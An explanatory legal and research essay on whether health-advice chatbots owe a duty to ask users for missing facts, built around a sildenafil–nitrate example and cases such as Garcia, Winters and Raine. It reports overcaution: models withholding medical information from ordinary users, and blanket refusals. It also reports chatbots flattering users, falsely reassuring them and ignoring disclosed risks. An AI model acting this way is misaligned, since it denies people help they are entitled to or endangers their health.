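The Wayfinding AI differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from the questions. The researchers also excluded mental health and told participants not to act on anything they learned.

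User ratings don't measure health outcomes, and they are especially weak evidence about missing context. The man who was told "50 mg" would probably have rated that quick, clear answer highly, because he didn't know what the application had failed to ask. The ratings do show that many people will put up with questions, which weakens the argument that asking would drive users away.

### Having the fact and using it

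Asking about a user's circumstances is useful mainly if they affect which advice is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much they do. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be chronically ill, poor and isolated.

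In this study, OpenAI's o3 model, rather than human raters, scored every reply for safety on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored each reply twice, once without seeing the user's profile and once with it. Replies to highly vulnerable users scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For users with low vulnerability, the profile made little difference or slightly raised the score.

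The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question itself. When o3 was given the user's profile, this raised its scores for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4. Those scores were still about a point below the ones it gave without the profile.

The remaining gap has two likely causes. The profile held 14 facts and the models received at most five, so some of the unsafe advice may have come from missing facts. The models may also have received an important fact and not acted on it. Asking more questions would help only with the first problem. The study can't separate the two, and it didn't let the models ask anything. The researchers also didn't check o3's scores against those of human experts, so the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three models, is more reliable than its size.

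Real conversations suggest that ignored facts are a large part of the problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan agreed to share. They contain 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, with models up to GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on the same seven-point scale, with 3 or less counted as high-risk. In each country, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk even when the rater had no other information about the user.

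In 5,657 of the conversations, the users had revealed something relevant to their health in earlier chats. When the rater received those facts, it changed about one in four of its low-risk ratings to high-risk, but only 6% to 10% of its high-risk ratings to low-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. An exercise plan that suits most people may be dangerous for someone who has just had surgery.

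In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the decisive fact, such as an ulcer or suicidal thoughts, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT often used these disclosures to adjust the tone and content of its replies, but it didn't add a warning or refer the person to a professional, and asking the user again would not have fixed that.

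Some of those failures may have occurred because the model lacked access to the relevant facts. In 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT did not carry memories from one chat to the next, so facts in old conversations were unavailable to it, much like the nitroglycerin record in the pharmacy chain's computer. The participants were also paid online workers, not a representative sample of any country. The scores are an AI model's estimates of risk, not records of harm.

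ChatGPT's high-risk rate, scored without the user's history, rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This may be because newer models refused less and answered more, but the data can't confirm it.

Whether a model uses a reply also depends on how the reply should change its advice. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 467 questions, some in pairs where changing one fact about the patient changes the right advice. Models did well when the fact pointed directly to a familiar contraindication, but struggled when it should have narrowed or removed a warning. Often their reasoning mentioned the new fact, but their final answer stayed the same.

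If the man answers "nitroglycerin", a recent model will probably recognise the danger. But other users may answer several questions and then get a warning about a risk their answers had already ruled out. They could reasonably conclude that answering is a waste of time.

### What people volunteer

A duty to ask for missing facts would matter less if people volunteered the important ones. The best evidence that they often don't comes from the experiment behind the headache example Andrew Bean gave NPR. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three AI models or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or went directly to websites they trusted.

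Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and each participant received up to two. For each scenario, the participant had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming conditions.

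To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. In the other nine, nearly a third of the sample, the user apparently never added to the first account. One participant held back information on purpose to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

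These participants had read a full description of the case, including irrelevant details, so they had to choose what to pass on. Real patients have a stronger reason to choose well, but they have no written summary and may be embarrassed or frightened.

Missing information explains only part of the poor results. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when working alone, partly because people's messages were incomplete and partly because the models misread them. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, and participants had often seen the right suggestion without picking it out. Better questions would help the models suggest relevant conditions more often, but the models also need to give clearer answers so that people can recognize the right suggestion.

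Participants in the trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. Current models know more medicine and, judging by PSEBench, may ask for missing facts more readily. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do with today's models, but a better guide to what people leave out, since that depends less on the model.

The real chats that Paruchuri and colleagues collected show the same tendency. Users requested information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation. After one request, the next message was another request 57% of the time. One user asked how to lower a lab result and mentioned only later that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something they could act on. Mental health chats were an exception, because users often began by explaining what was troubling them.

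A survey in *Safe for Whom?* fits the idea that people will often give the right facts once somebody asks. Kempermann and colleagues showed people 14 facts, such as their income and debts, and asked which they would be most likely to include when seeking advice from an AI system. On health topics, an average of 4.5 of their top five were also in the top five that professionals considered most relevant to safety. But the list itself works like a set of questions, and ranking facts on it is much easier than thinking of them unprompted, so the result may not mean that people would volunteer them.

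Many benchmarks use simulated patients, which are much cheaper to study than real people. Bean and colleagues tested this substitution by repeating their experiment with an AI model as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and how well they did on a scenario had no relationship to how well people did on it. AskBench also uses a simulated user, which has every missing detail and supplies it on request, so its improvement from 42% to 73% is probably more than real users would get.

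## When should an AI system be expected to ask?

A stranger at a bus stop can tell a man the usual dose of sildenafil without asking about his heart, but a doctor can't. US courts haven't settled where a chat application falls between them. The law could impose no duty on the company, a duty to use the facts the user has typed, a duty to ask for missing facts before giving individual advice, or the full standard of a health professional. The man with nitroglycerin typed only a question about dose, so he has no case unless the company had a duty to ask him for more information.

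### A book, or advice from a stranger

In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a guide, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Tone (2026), who writes for the free speech organisation FIRE, makes a strong case in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* for treating general information from chatbots the same way. Tone points out that an AI developer can't review every reply the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it. A developer that fears lawsuits will therefore stop its models from discussing whole subjects, starting with practical ones where a mistake could hurt somebody.

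Tone also compares a chatbot to a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide whether to act on what he hears.

The law professor Jane Bambauer is more cautious in a 2023 essay on negligent AI speech. According to the University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech*, she would have courts start by presuming that AI output is like Google search results or mass media. But she accepts that a specialised medical system might owe its users the same duty a professional adviser owes a client. Her introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, warns that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both.

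She also draws a "useful, if strained analogy" between AI systems and precocious children, whose parents may be liable for supervising them carelessly. The legal review site Jotwell explains that this might lead courts to look at what a developer does to find and fix recurring harms. If several users had told a company that they fainted after taking sildenafil with nitrates, it would struggle to explain why its system still didn't ask whether users were taking both.

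The book and the stranger are poor comparisons when the complaint is about missing context. A book can't ask its readers anything, and the visitor in *Yania* could see the water, whereas the man with nitroglycerin doesn't know there is a danger. Tone acknowledges that chatbots hold extended conversations but thinks it unreasonable to expect developers to track every user's circumstances. That is a good point when the danger lies in what a user secretly plans to do, but it is much weaker for nitrates, because the danger is on the drug's label and a single question would supply the missing fact.

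Even so, the no-duty position is right for many questions. If the man had asked how sildenafil works, he would have wanted general information, like an encyclopedia entry, which the system could give without asking for his medical history.

### Only the facts the user has given

Under a narrower duty, the company would be liable if its application ignored a mention of nitroglycerin in the conversation, but not if it failed to find out about the drug. This is close to what the Illinois court required of the pharmacy in *Happel*. The best argument for the narrower duty is certainty. A company can test whether its system uses the facts it receives, and a court can check the transcript. The company doesn't have to guess which questions a jury will later say it should have asked. It also doesn't have to collect more personal information.

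This duty would still matter, since users in the shared ChatGPT histories had often disclosed the decisive fact before getting a dangerous reply. But it wouldn't help people who don't know which facts to mention, and, as in *Happel*, it would give companies a reason not to ask.

### Asking before giving individual advice

The argument for a duty to ask is that the company chose to give individual advice and could easily have asked. In the draft article *Defensive AI*, Gringras finds a basis for such a duty in section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, people who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. They are then liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if the other person is hurt by relying on them.

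One of Gringras's examples is a 1935 New York case about a woman who fell ill in a department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store hadn't owed her medical care, but it had put her where no passer-by would see that she needed an ambulance. Gringras argues that a reassuring, incomplete reply from a chatbot does something similar, because it removes the worry that would have led the user to see a doctor. He adds that liability covers only the help the company undertook to give, so a page of search links is different from a paragraph that addresses the user as "you".

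Gringras is mainly concerned with systems that recognise a danger but don't disclose it. Extending his argument to systems that fail to ask a question seems reasonable for the sildenafil reply. "50 mg, about an hour before sex" sounds complete, so a man who gets that answer has less reason to phone a pharmacist.

English law may reach a similar result by looking at what the company offered. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that the scope of a chatbot provider's duty will depend heavily on how the provider describes the product. If it markets an "intelligent assistant", users can arguably expect the service of a human secretary. He doubts that a general disclaimer would eliminate the duty, since it wouldn't do so for a person who gave detailed medical advice for a fee. But he also doubts that courts would extend the duty to everything a chatbot can be manipulated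 into saying.

A good secretary, though, would tell the man to ask a pharmacist rather than take his medical history. Wong's approach therefore does little for someone who asks a general assistant about sildenafil, but much more for someone who asks a pharmacy-branded application.

Wong relies partly on *Khan v Meadows* (2021). A woman consulted her doctor to find out whether she carried the haemophilia gene, and the doctor negligently failed to discover that she did. Her son was born with haemophilia and also has autism. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism. According to Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*, the scope of a professional's duty follows from the purpose of the advice, judged objectively. The man's purpose was to take the tablet safely. Harm from a dangerous interaction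 falls within that purpose, but harm from contaminated fake tablets probably would not.

Another English case, the UK Supreme Court's *Darnley (Appellant) v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (Respondent)* (2018), shows how a court can set a standard for someone who isn't a member of a profession. Michael Darnley went to a Croydon hospital in May 2010 after a blow to the head, and he and a friend told the receptionist that he was really unwell. She told him he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within thirty minutes. He left after nineteen minutes and suffered permanent brain damage.

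The court compared the receptionist with an averagely competent and well-informed person doing the same job, according to NHS Resolution's *Supreme Court Judgment* (2018). A court could similarly ask what a competent person would do when giving out doses under a pharmacy's name, without treating the application as a doctor. But the receptionist gave misleading information to someone who had come to the hospital as a patient, and the court didn't decide whether she should have asked him anything.

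US financial regulators already expect some software to ask clients for information. Robo-advisers are registered investment advisers that use algorithms to advise clients online, often with little human contact. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017), the federal securities regulator, covers how they can meet their obligations under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Those obligations include fitting advice to the client's finances and goals (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *PwC Discusses SEC’s Increased Scrutiny of Robo-Advisers*, 2017), so the adviser has to find out what those are. The guidance sets no minimum number of questions, but according to the National Law Review, a robo-adviser has to collect enough information to conclude that its advice suits each client, and it may limit the services it offers.

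So a duty to ask for missing context can work for software. But this particular duty comes from a statute that covers registered advisers, and it doesn't make anyone liable for a chat application's advice about tablets.

### The full professional standard

Etkin and Joralemon come closest to defending a clinical standard in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*. Doctors can't prescribe most illicit drugs, but they can counsel patients who use them, and professional bodies encourage this. Clinicians therefore already know how to give useful advice on a dangerous subject, and Etkin and Joralemon see no reason for AI developers to start from scratch. They also report that the average share of AI medical replies with disclaimers fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, which leaves users with fewer reminders that no clinician is involved.

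Etkin and Joralemon want AI advice to be "contextually anchored", by which they mainly mean that a system should distinguish people who want to stay safe from people who want help with a crime such as making drugs. They don't require AI systems to ask when unsure, but their comparison with clinicians supports it, because a clinician who wasn't sure would ask.

They propose using clinical practice as a benchmark without adopting all of malpractice law. They acknowledge that malpractice standards don't apply to unlicensed algorithms and that no court has yet defined a reasonable AI system. A full professional standard would also require much more than asking questions. In the remote prescribing cases, boards often wanted a physical examination, so an application that can't examine anyone would fall short of that standard whenever it gave a dose. The company would have to stop giving doses,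 even to the large majority who could safely take the drug.

A duty to ask for missing facts before giving individual advice avoids that result and has a plausible basis in the law on undertakings. It is the most defensible of the four positions, provided that courts can tell companies which facts to ask about.

### Which facts are worth a question

The prescribing and pharmacy cases suggest several considerations, the most important being how severe and how reversible the harm would be. A user who gets a rash from a skin cream can stop using it, but a heart attack may be fatal.

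Whether a system should ask also depends on how common the missing fact is among the people asking. Few people take both sildenafil and a nitrate, but men who ask about sildenafil are more likely than most people to take a nitrate, because erectile dysfunction and heart disease often occur together. Dispensing records suggest that about 2% of patients who fill sildenafil prescriptions have an overlapping nitrate prescription.

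Urology Times describes a study of insurance claims in which more than 800,000 patients had filled at least two prescriptions. Only 376 of them had filled prescriptions for two drugs that should never be taken together, and in 263 of those cases the drugs were sildenafil and a nitrate. For a company that wanted to ask about just one dangerous pair of drugs, sildenafil and nitrates would be the obvious choice.

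A question is most useful when the user knows the fact and nobody else involved does. The prescriber may not know about the nitroglycerin, since most of the overlapping prescriptions in the dispensing records were written by different providers. If the application can see a medication list, it should check that first and ask the user to confirm it. Asking doesn't help if the user doesn't know either, as with hepatitis C that hasn't caused symptoms.

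The duty should also be stronger when the advice is more specific. If the system tells the man that doses vary and some people shouldn't take the drug, he still has to find out whether he can take it and how much. Giving him a dose and a time suggests that he can go ahead, much as CVS's short list in *Cottam* suggested that it was complete.

Finally, asking imposes a burden of the kind that the court weighed in *Happel*. In a chat application, most of that burden falls on users, who have to read the question and reply.

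### One vague question, or a box to tick

To satisfy the duty, a company has to ask in a way that brings out the fact that matters. One broad question, like the one Ancier asked his customers, may not do that. The American Medical Association's guidelines, which the Washington Court of Appeals quoted in his case, tell online prescribers to obtain "a reliable medical history".

The robo-adviser guidance is more practical. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2017), a robo-adviser should consider whether clients' answers to its questionnaire give it enough information to support its advice, whether clients will understand the questions or need examples, and how it handles contradictory answers. CLS Blue Sky Blog noted that many questionnaires left clients little room to add context and included no follow-up questions.

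The wording of the question matters a lot for sildenafil. A man who knows his nitrates only as his chest tablets can't reliably answer "Do you take nitrates?" "Do you take any heart medicine?" misses people who use "poppers", inhaled recreational drugs that are also dangerous with sildenafil. The word "take" can also mislead, because many patients carry nitroglycerin for occasional attacks of chest pain and may not have used it for months. A better question would be, "Do you take or carry anything for chest pain, such as nitroglycerin tablets or a spray, or use poppers?"

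A tick box that reads "I have no medical reason to avoid this drug" is worse, because the man would have to work out for himself what he came to the application to learn. The company gets a record of his agreement but learns nothing about his medicines. A box that names nitroglycerin would be better, though he could still tick it without reading it. If he ticks the box after mentioning chest pain earlier in the conversation, the application should detect the conflict and ask again.

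### An illustrative calculation

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Courts rarely put numbers into this test, but it is a convenient way to combine most of the considerations above. An application should ask a question when:

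p × q × L × t > c

Here p is the share of users to whom the hidden fact applies, and q is the chance that such a user is harmed if nobody asks. L is the resulting loss in dollars, t is the chance that asking prevents the harm, and c is the cost of asking one user. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Sildenafil and nitrates | Mild skin cream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with the hidden fact (p) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
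| Chance of harm if nobody asks (q) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Loss (L) | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance that asking prevents the loss (t) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value of asking one user (p × q × L × t) | $70 | 1.4 cents |
| Cost of asking one user (c) | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The application has to ask 100 people about nitrates to reach one man who takes them. This costs $50 in total and prevents an expected loss of $7,000, which is 140 times the cost. Asking about the skin cream, however, costs about 36 times what it is worth.

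The least certain number for sildenafil is q. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 61,487 Swedish men who had had a heart attack or a procedure to open their coronary arteries. After statistical adjustment, men prescribed both a nitrate and a drug of sildenafil's type died at about 1.4 times the rate of men prescribed only a nitrate. HealthDay's *PDE5 Inhibitors Prescribed for Men on Oral Nitrates for IHD* (2022) reports that a Danish study found no link between prescribing both and cardiovascular harm. That study used the records of 249,541 men with heart disease, according to the American College of Cardiology's *PDE5 Inhibitors and Nitrates in Men With Ischemic Heart Disease* (2022).

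Neither study shows what happens when a man takes both drugs on the same evening. Some men with both prescriptions may have known to take them at different times, which would make the combination look safer than it is for someone who doesn't know to do that.

The conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of q. With the other numbers unchanged, the question about nitrates is worth asking as long as q is above about 1 in 7,000. The formula is much less help with questions that are neither obviously worthwhile nor obviously pointless, because small changes in a guess will change the answer.

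### How ten questions can be worse than one

The formula treats each question separately, but earlier questions can make users quit before they reach later ones. Suppose the application asks ten questions like the one about skin cream before it asks about nitrates, and 3% of the remaining users quit at each one. About 26% of users will have quit before the nitrate question. If nobody else asks them about nitrates, about $18 of that question's $70 value is lost. The ten earlier questions also take up to $5 of each user's time and are worth 14 cents in total.

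The 3% is a guess, and the volunteers in Google's trial didn't mind a few relevant questions. But a company that adds questions only to protect itself from lawsuits could leave its users less safe. A company should ask the most valuable question first and stop when the next one isn't worth the trouble. Courts would need to accept that a company can reasonably skip a low-value question, even if the rare harm it would have prevented later happens.

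### Privacy, lies and refusals

Questions about health produce sensitive data, and companies have misused such data. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2023 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing prescription information with Facebook and Google despite its privacy promises. The online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in a similar case. It had collected some of the information by asking people about their mental health in its intake questionnaire.

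These cases support limits on what companies do with answers more than they support a rule against asking. An application can use the word "nitroglycerin" to change its advice without selling it to an advertiser or keeping it for years. Sometimes it doesn't need the answer at all and could reply: "If you take or carry nitroglycerin or anything else for chest pain, don't take sildenafil. Otherwise, the usual dose is 50 mg." The man would then learn what he needs without disclosing anything. This works well when there is one dangerous fact and the user can recognise it from a short description, but badly when the right advice depends on six facts at once. Some people will also skip the warning and read only the dose.

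Some users will lie. One of Ancier's witnesses said that a quarter of patients lie. Even if a quarter of the men who take nitrates did so, asking the question would still be worth more than $50 per user. A company that asked a clear question and got a false answer would also have a good defence, unless something else in the conversation should have made it doubt the answer.

A more serious objection is that companies will respond to liability by refusing to discuss medicines. Etkin and Joralemon call blanket refusal an "abdication" that sends people to less reliable sources. Gringras tested six leading models and reports that they withheld important medical information from ordinary users but gave it to people who wrote like doctors. He blames the safety training that companies use to reduce the risk of bad advice. His study is evidence that caution can make answers worse, but it did not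 measure what happened to patients. There also seems to be no published research on where people go after a chatbot refuses to answer a question about drugs.

A duty to elicit missing context is less likely than a full professional standard to make companies refuse to answer, because a company can ask its question and then give the dose the user asked about. It may still find refusal cheaper. Gringras's theory of undertakings wouldn't necessarily prevent that, since a user who gets a flat refusal has no false reassurance to rely on. A court that wants companies to keep answering should therefore avoid requiring too many questions.

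### Proving what would have happened

If the company should have asked, the man still has to show that the question would have saved him. The 0.7 in the calculation combines three probabilities. Suppose 90% of men in his position would have answered truthfully, the application would then have changed its advice 95% of the time, and 80% of the men would have followed the new advice. The chance of all three is about 68%, which is enough for a court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard.

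If each step were only 75% likely, the chance would fall to 42% and the man should lose. The question would still have been worth asking, at $42 per user. So if every case looked like this, a company could skip a worthwhile question for thousands of people and never have to pay.

The main evidence that he would have told the truth is his own testimony, but a court can look for support in what he did at other times. If he had told his pharmacist about the nitroglycerin, or had always listed it on medical forms, a jury could infer that he would have told the application too. Telling the ambulance crew would count for less, because people who think they are dying are more willing to risk embarrassment.

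It is easier to find out whether the advice would have changed. Gringras points out that AI conversations leave an exact transcript and that a court can put a new version of the question to the same model. An expert could add "I carry nitroglycerin for angina" to the man's conversation and run it a hundred times. If the application gave a warning in 96 of those runs, there would be little dispute that the advice would have changed. The company could use the same test in its defence.

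The test needs the original model, system prompt and settings, which companies often replace. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to think early about preserving logs and records of testing. The firm was commenting on *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The statement recognises that a system's reasoning may be impossible to recover afterwards. Rerunning the conversation partly avoids this problem, because the court needs to know what the application would have replied, not why.

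The statement also supports looking beyond the single reply. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a negligence claim should focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the AI to make a false statement. An application that never asks about nitrates results from such decisions, so the man could ask for evidence of what the company tested.

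Some US courts make causation easier to prove. In *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let a patient's case go to a jury on evidence that negligence had increased the risk of harm. Gringras says section 323 requires only the increased risk, but the jury still has to find that the increased risk was a substantial factor in the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis cut a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim for the lost chance although he would probably have died anyway. A similar rule could help the man whose chain of events was only 42% likely. But some states reject lost-chance claims, and others limit them to medical malpractice, which might not cover a chat application.

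English law makes an exception to its ordinary test for causation when several careless parties contribute to one injury and no single contribution was necessary or enough to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce, in its statement, sees no reason in principle why this exception couldn't apply to AI. The man probably wouldn't need it. If his doctor, his pharmacist and the application all failed to ask, each failure can count as a cause under the ordinary test, because a truthful answer could have saved him if any one of them had asked.

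His own conduct could still reduce what he recovers. Mishcon de Reya cites the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A man who had read the warning about nitrates and took the tablet anyway would be in a similar position. If he never knew that his nitroglycerin was a nitrate, it would be much harder to blame him for not mentioning it. Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to find fault with non-commercial users than with businesses.

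## What have courts said about chatbot companies' duties?

US courts have begun to rule on suits against chatbot companies, mostly over suicides and violence. Some of the rulings described here address whether a company owes its users a duty of care and whether a chat application is a product, but none decides whether a chatbot should have asked for missing context. These rulings come from early stages, when a judge typically assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

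### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI characters. He grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed her other claims to proceed, including those against Google.

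The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied that controlling the app was enough to create such a relationship, but Conway found no authority for that. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk of harm and who can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before the app's release. If so, they had to "lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken".

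This test would help the man with nitroglycerin if he lived in Florida, because the pharmacy chain controls its application and the danger was foreseeable. He wouldn't have to show that the application was like a doctor. However, the test doesn't specify which precaution the company must take, so a warning about nitrates might satisfy it just as a question would.

On product liability, Conway held that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide concerned content. Her design complaints included the characters' human mannerisms, the lack of a way to report problems, and the app's failure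 to confirm users' ages.

The part of the ruling closest to a duty to ask for missing context concerns users' ages. Garcia alleged that the app did nothing to establish a user's age, and age should change how the app treats that user. An app that never asks about heart medicines arguably has the same kind of defect.

Conway only listed that allegation and didn't decide that the missing age check made the app defective. An app can also check age once, at sign-up, while a question about nitrates has to respond to what the user has typed. A company would argue that this makes the question part of the content. The man could reply with Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. He got his answer of "50 mg" because the application had no screening step before it.

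Garcia still had to prove that the app was defective and that it caused her son's death. The company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and in July 2025 Conway refused to certify one, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

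### What Scott Winters told ChatGPT

The pending case most like the man's is Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI. Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, filed it in San Francisco in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes it as reportedly the first suit to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Sam Nelson's parents had sued over drug advice two months earlier. The account below comes from the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI disputes the allegations.

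Winters described his intestinal and prostate conditions to ChatGPT and uploaded laboratory results and X-rays. When he started having dizzy spells in June 2025, he entered his blood pressure readings. On June 8 a spell forced him to abandon a sermon, and he spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly assured him that resting there was the right way to recover. One day he crawled to the bathroom and couldn't get back to the recliner, so he sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor, and it gave him instructions for moving across the floor. He also told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital.

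Hours before his emergency, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT allegedly attributed to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems. On July 13 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that immobility had caused it and thought smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms.

ChatGPT did ask him some questions. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it asked whether the result was his own and whether he had been tested recently. Most of the other questions that the complaint describes were offers of more help, such as a step-by-step plan for taking the antidepressants Lexapro and nortriptyline together. (The complaint covers only part of a very long chat history, so there may have been better questions elsewhere.)

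A clinician who heard about groin tenderness from a man who had barely left a recliner for weeks would probably have asked about leg swelling and shortness of breath. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) lists leg swelling among the warning signs that patients may not recognise. Winters doesn't claim that ChatGPT should have asked about leg swelling, nor does he plead failure to ask as a design defect. The defects he pleads are ChatGPT's humanlike manner, flattery, stored memory, encouragement of long exchanges, "compressed context windows" and lack of a mechanism for ending conversations during medical crises.

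Two of Winters's allegations come closer. One is that ChatGPT recommended Lexapro "without having a full clinical picture" of him. This could support a claim that it should have asked for more information, but Winters doesn't say what was missing. The other is that OpenAI's product collected extensive data about his symptoms and didn't act on it responsibly, which is much like the claim against the pharmacy in *Happel*. His case is mainly about facts ChatGPT already had.

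In places, the complaint treats ChatGPT's questions as part of the harm, describing those about the prostate test as a way to draw personal information out of him and the long exchanges as a way to keep him engaged. A company could therefore be sued for asking too few questions or too many. A court could avoid this conflict by considering each question's purpose. The answer to "Is either of your legs swollen?" could change the advice, whereas "Would you like a plan?" mostly invites another message.

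The remedies Winters wants would give a chatbot little opportunity to ask for missing context. He wants OpenAI to make its system refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and automatically end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. But the system may have to ask questions to find out that someone needs help. Ending the conversation could also be dangerous unless the system first tells the user to call an ambulance.

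Winters also relies on California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. If the court agrees that OpenAI broke it and that he meets the other conditions, it would presume that the company was careless unless OpenAI showed otherwise. That could hold a chatbot to nearly the full professional standard. He also cites a newer statute about AI systems that imply they have a health-care licence, but it took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

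OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri has responded publicly that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The company may also have good arguments on causation. Emergency staff examined Winters after the spell in church and told him he appeared stable. His wife, a registered nurse, and others around him urged him to get care. He alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to discount their advice, so a jury would have to decide how much of his delay the chatbot caused.

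### Raine and the other California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, which he had discussed with ChatGPT for months. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also pointed out that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This helps OpenAI argue that something else caused his death, but it also means he had told ChatGPT the most important fact about himself.

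The company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that forbid teenagers from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm (Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). A similar defence would be weak against the man with nitroglycerin, because he asked the pharmacy chain's application about a medicine, which is what the chain built it for.

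In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. In his order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), he found the cases complex enough to handle together and recommended coordinating them in San Francisco. He also paused all twelve, including any arguments about whether the complaints state a valid claim, until a judge was assigned to the group. He did not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

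The cases in this group are also poorly suited to establishing a duty to ask for missing context. In the petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers complained of persistent memory, a humanlike manner, flattery and pressure to keep talking, nearly the same list that Winters later used. In some of the cases, the user had plainly disclosed the danger. Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

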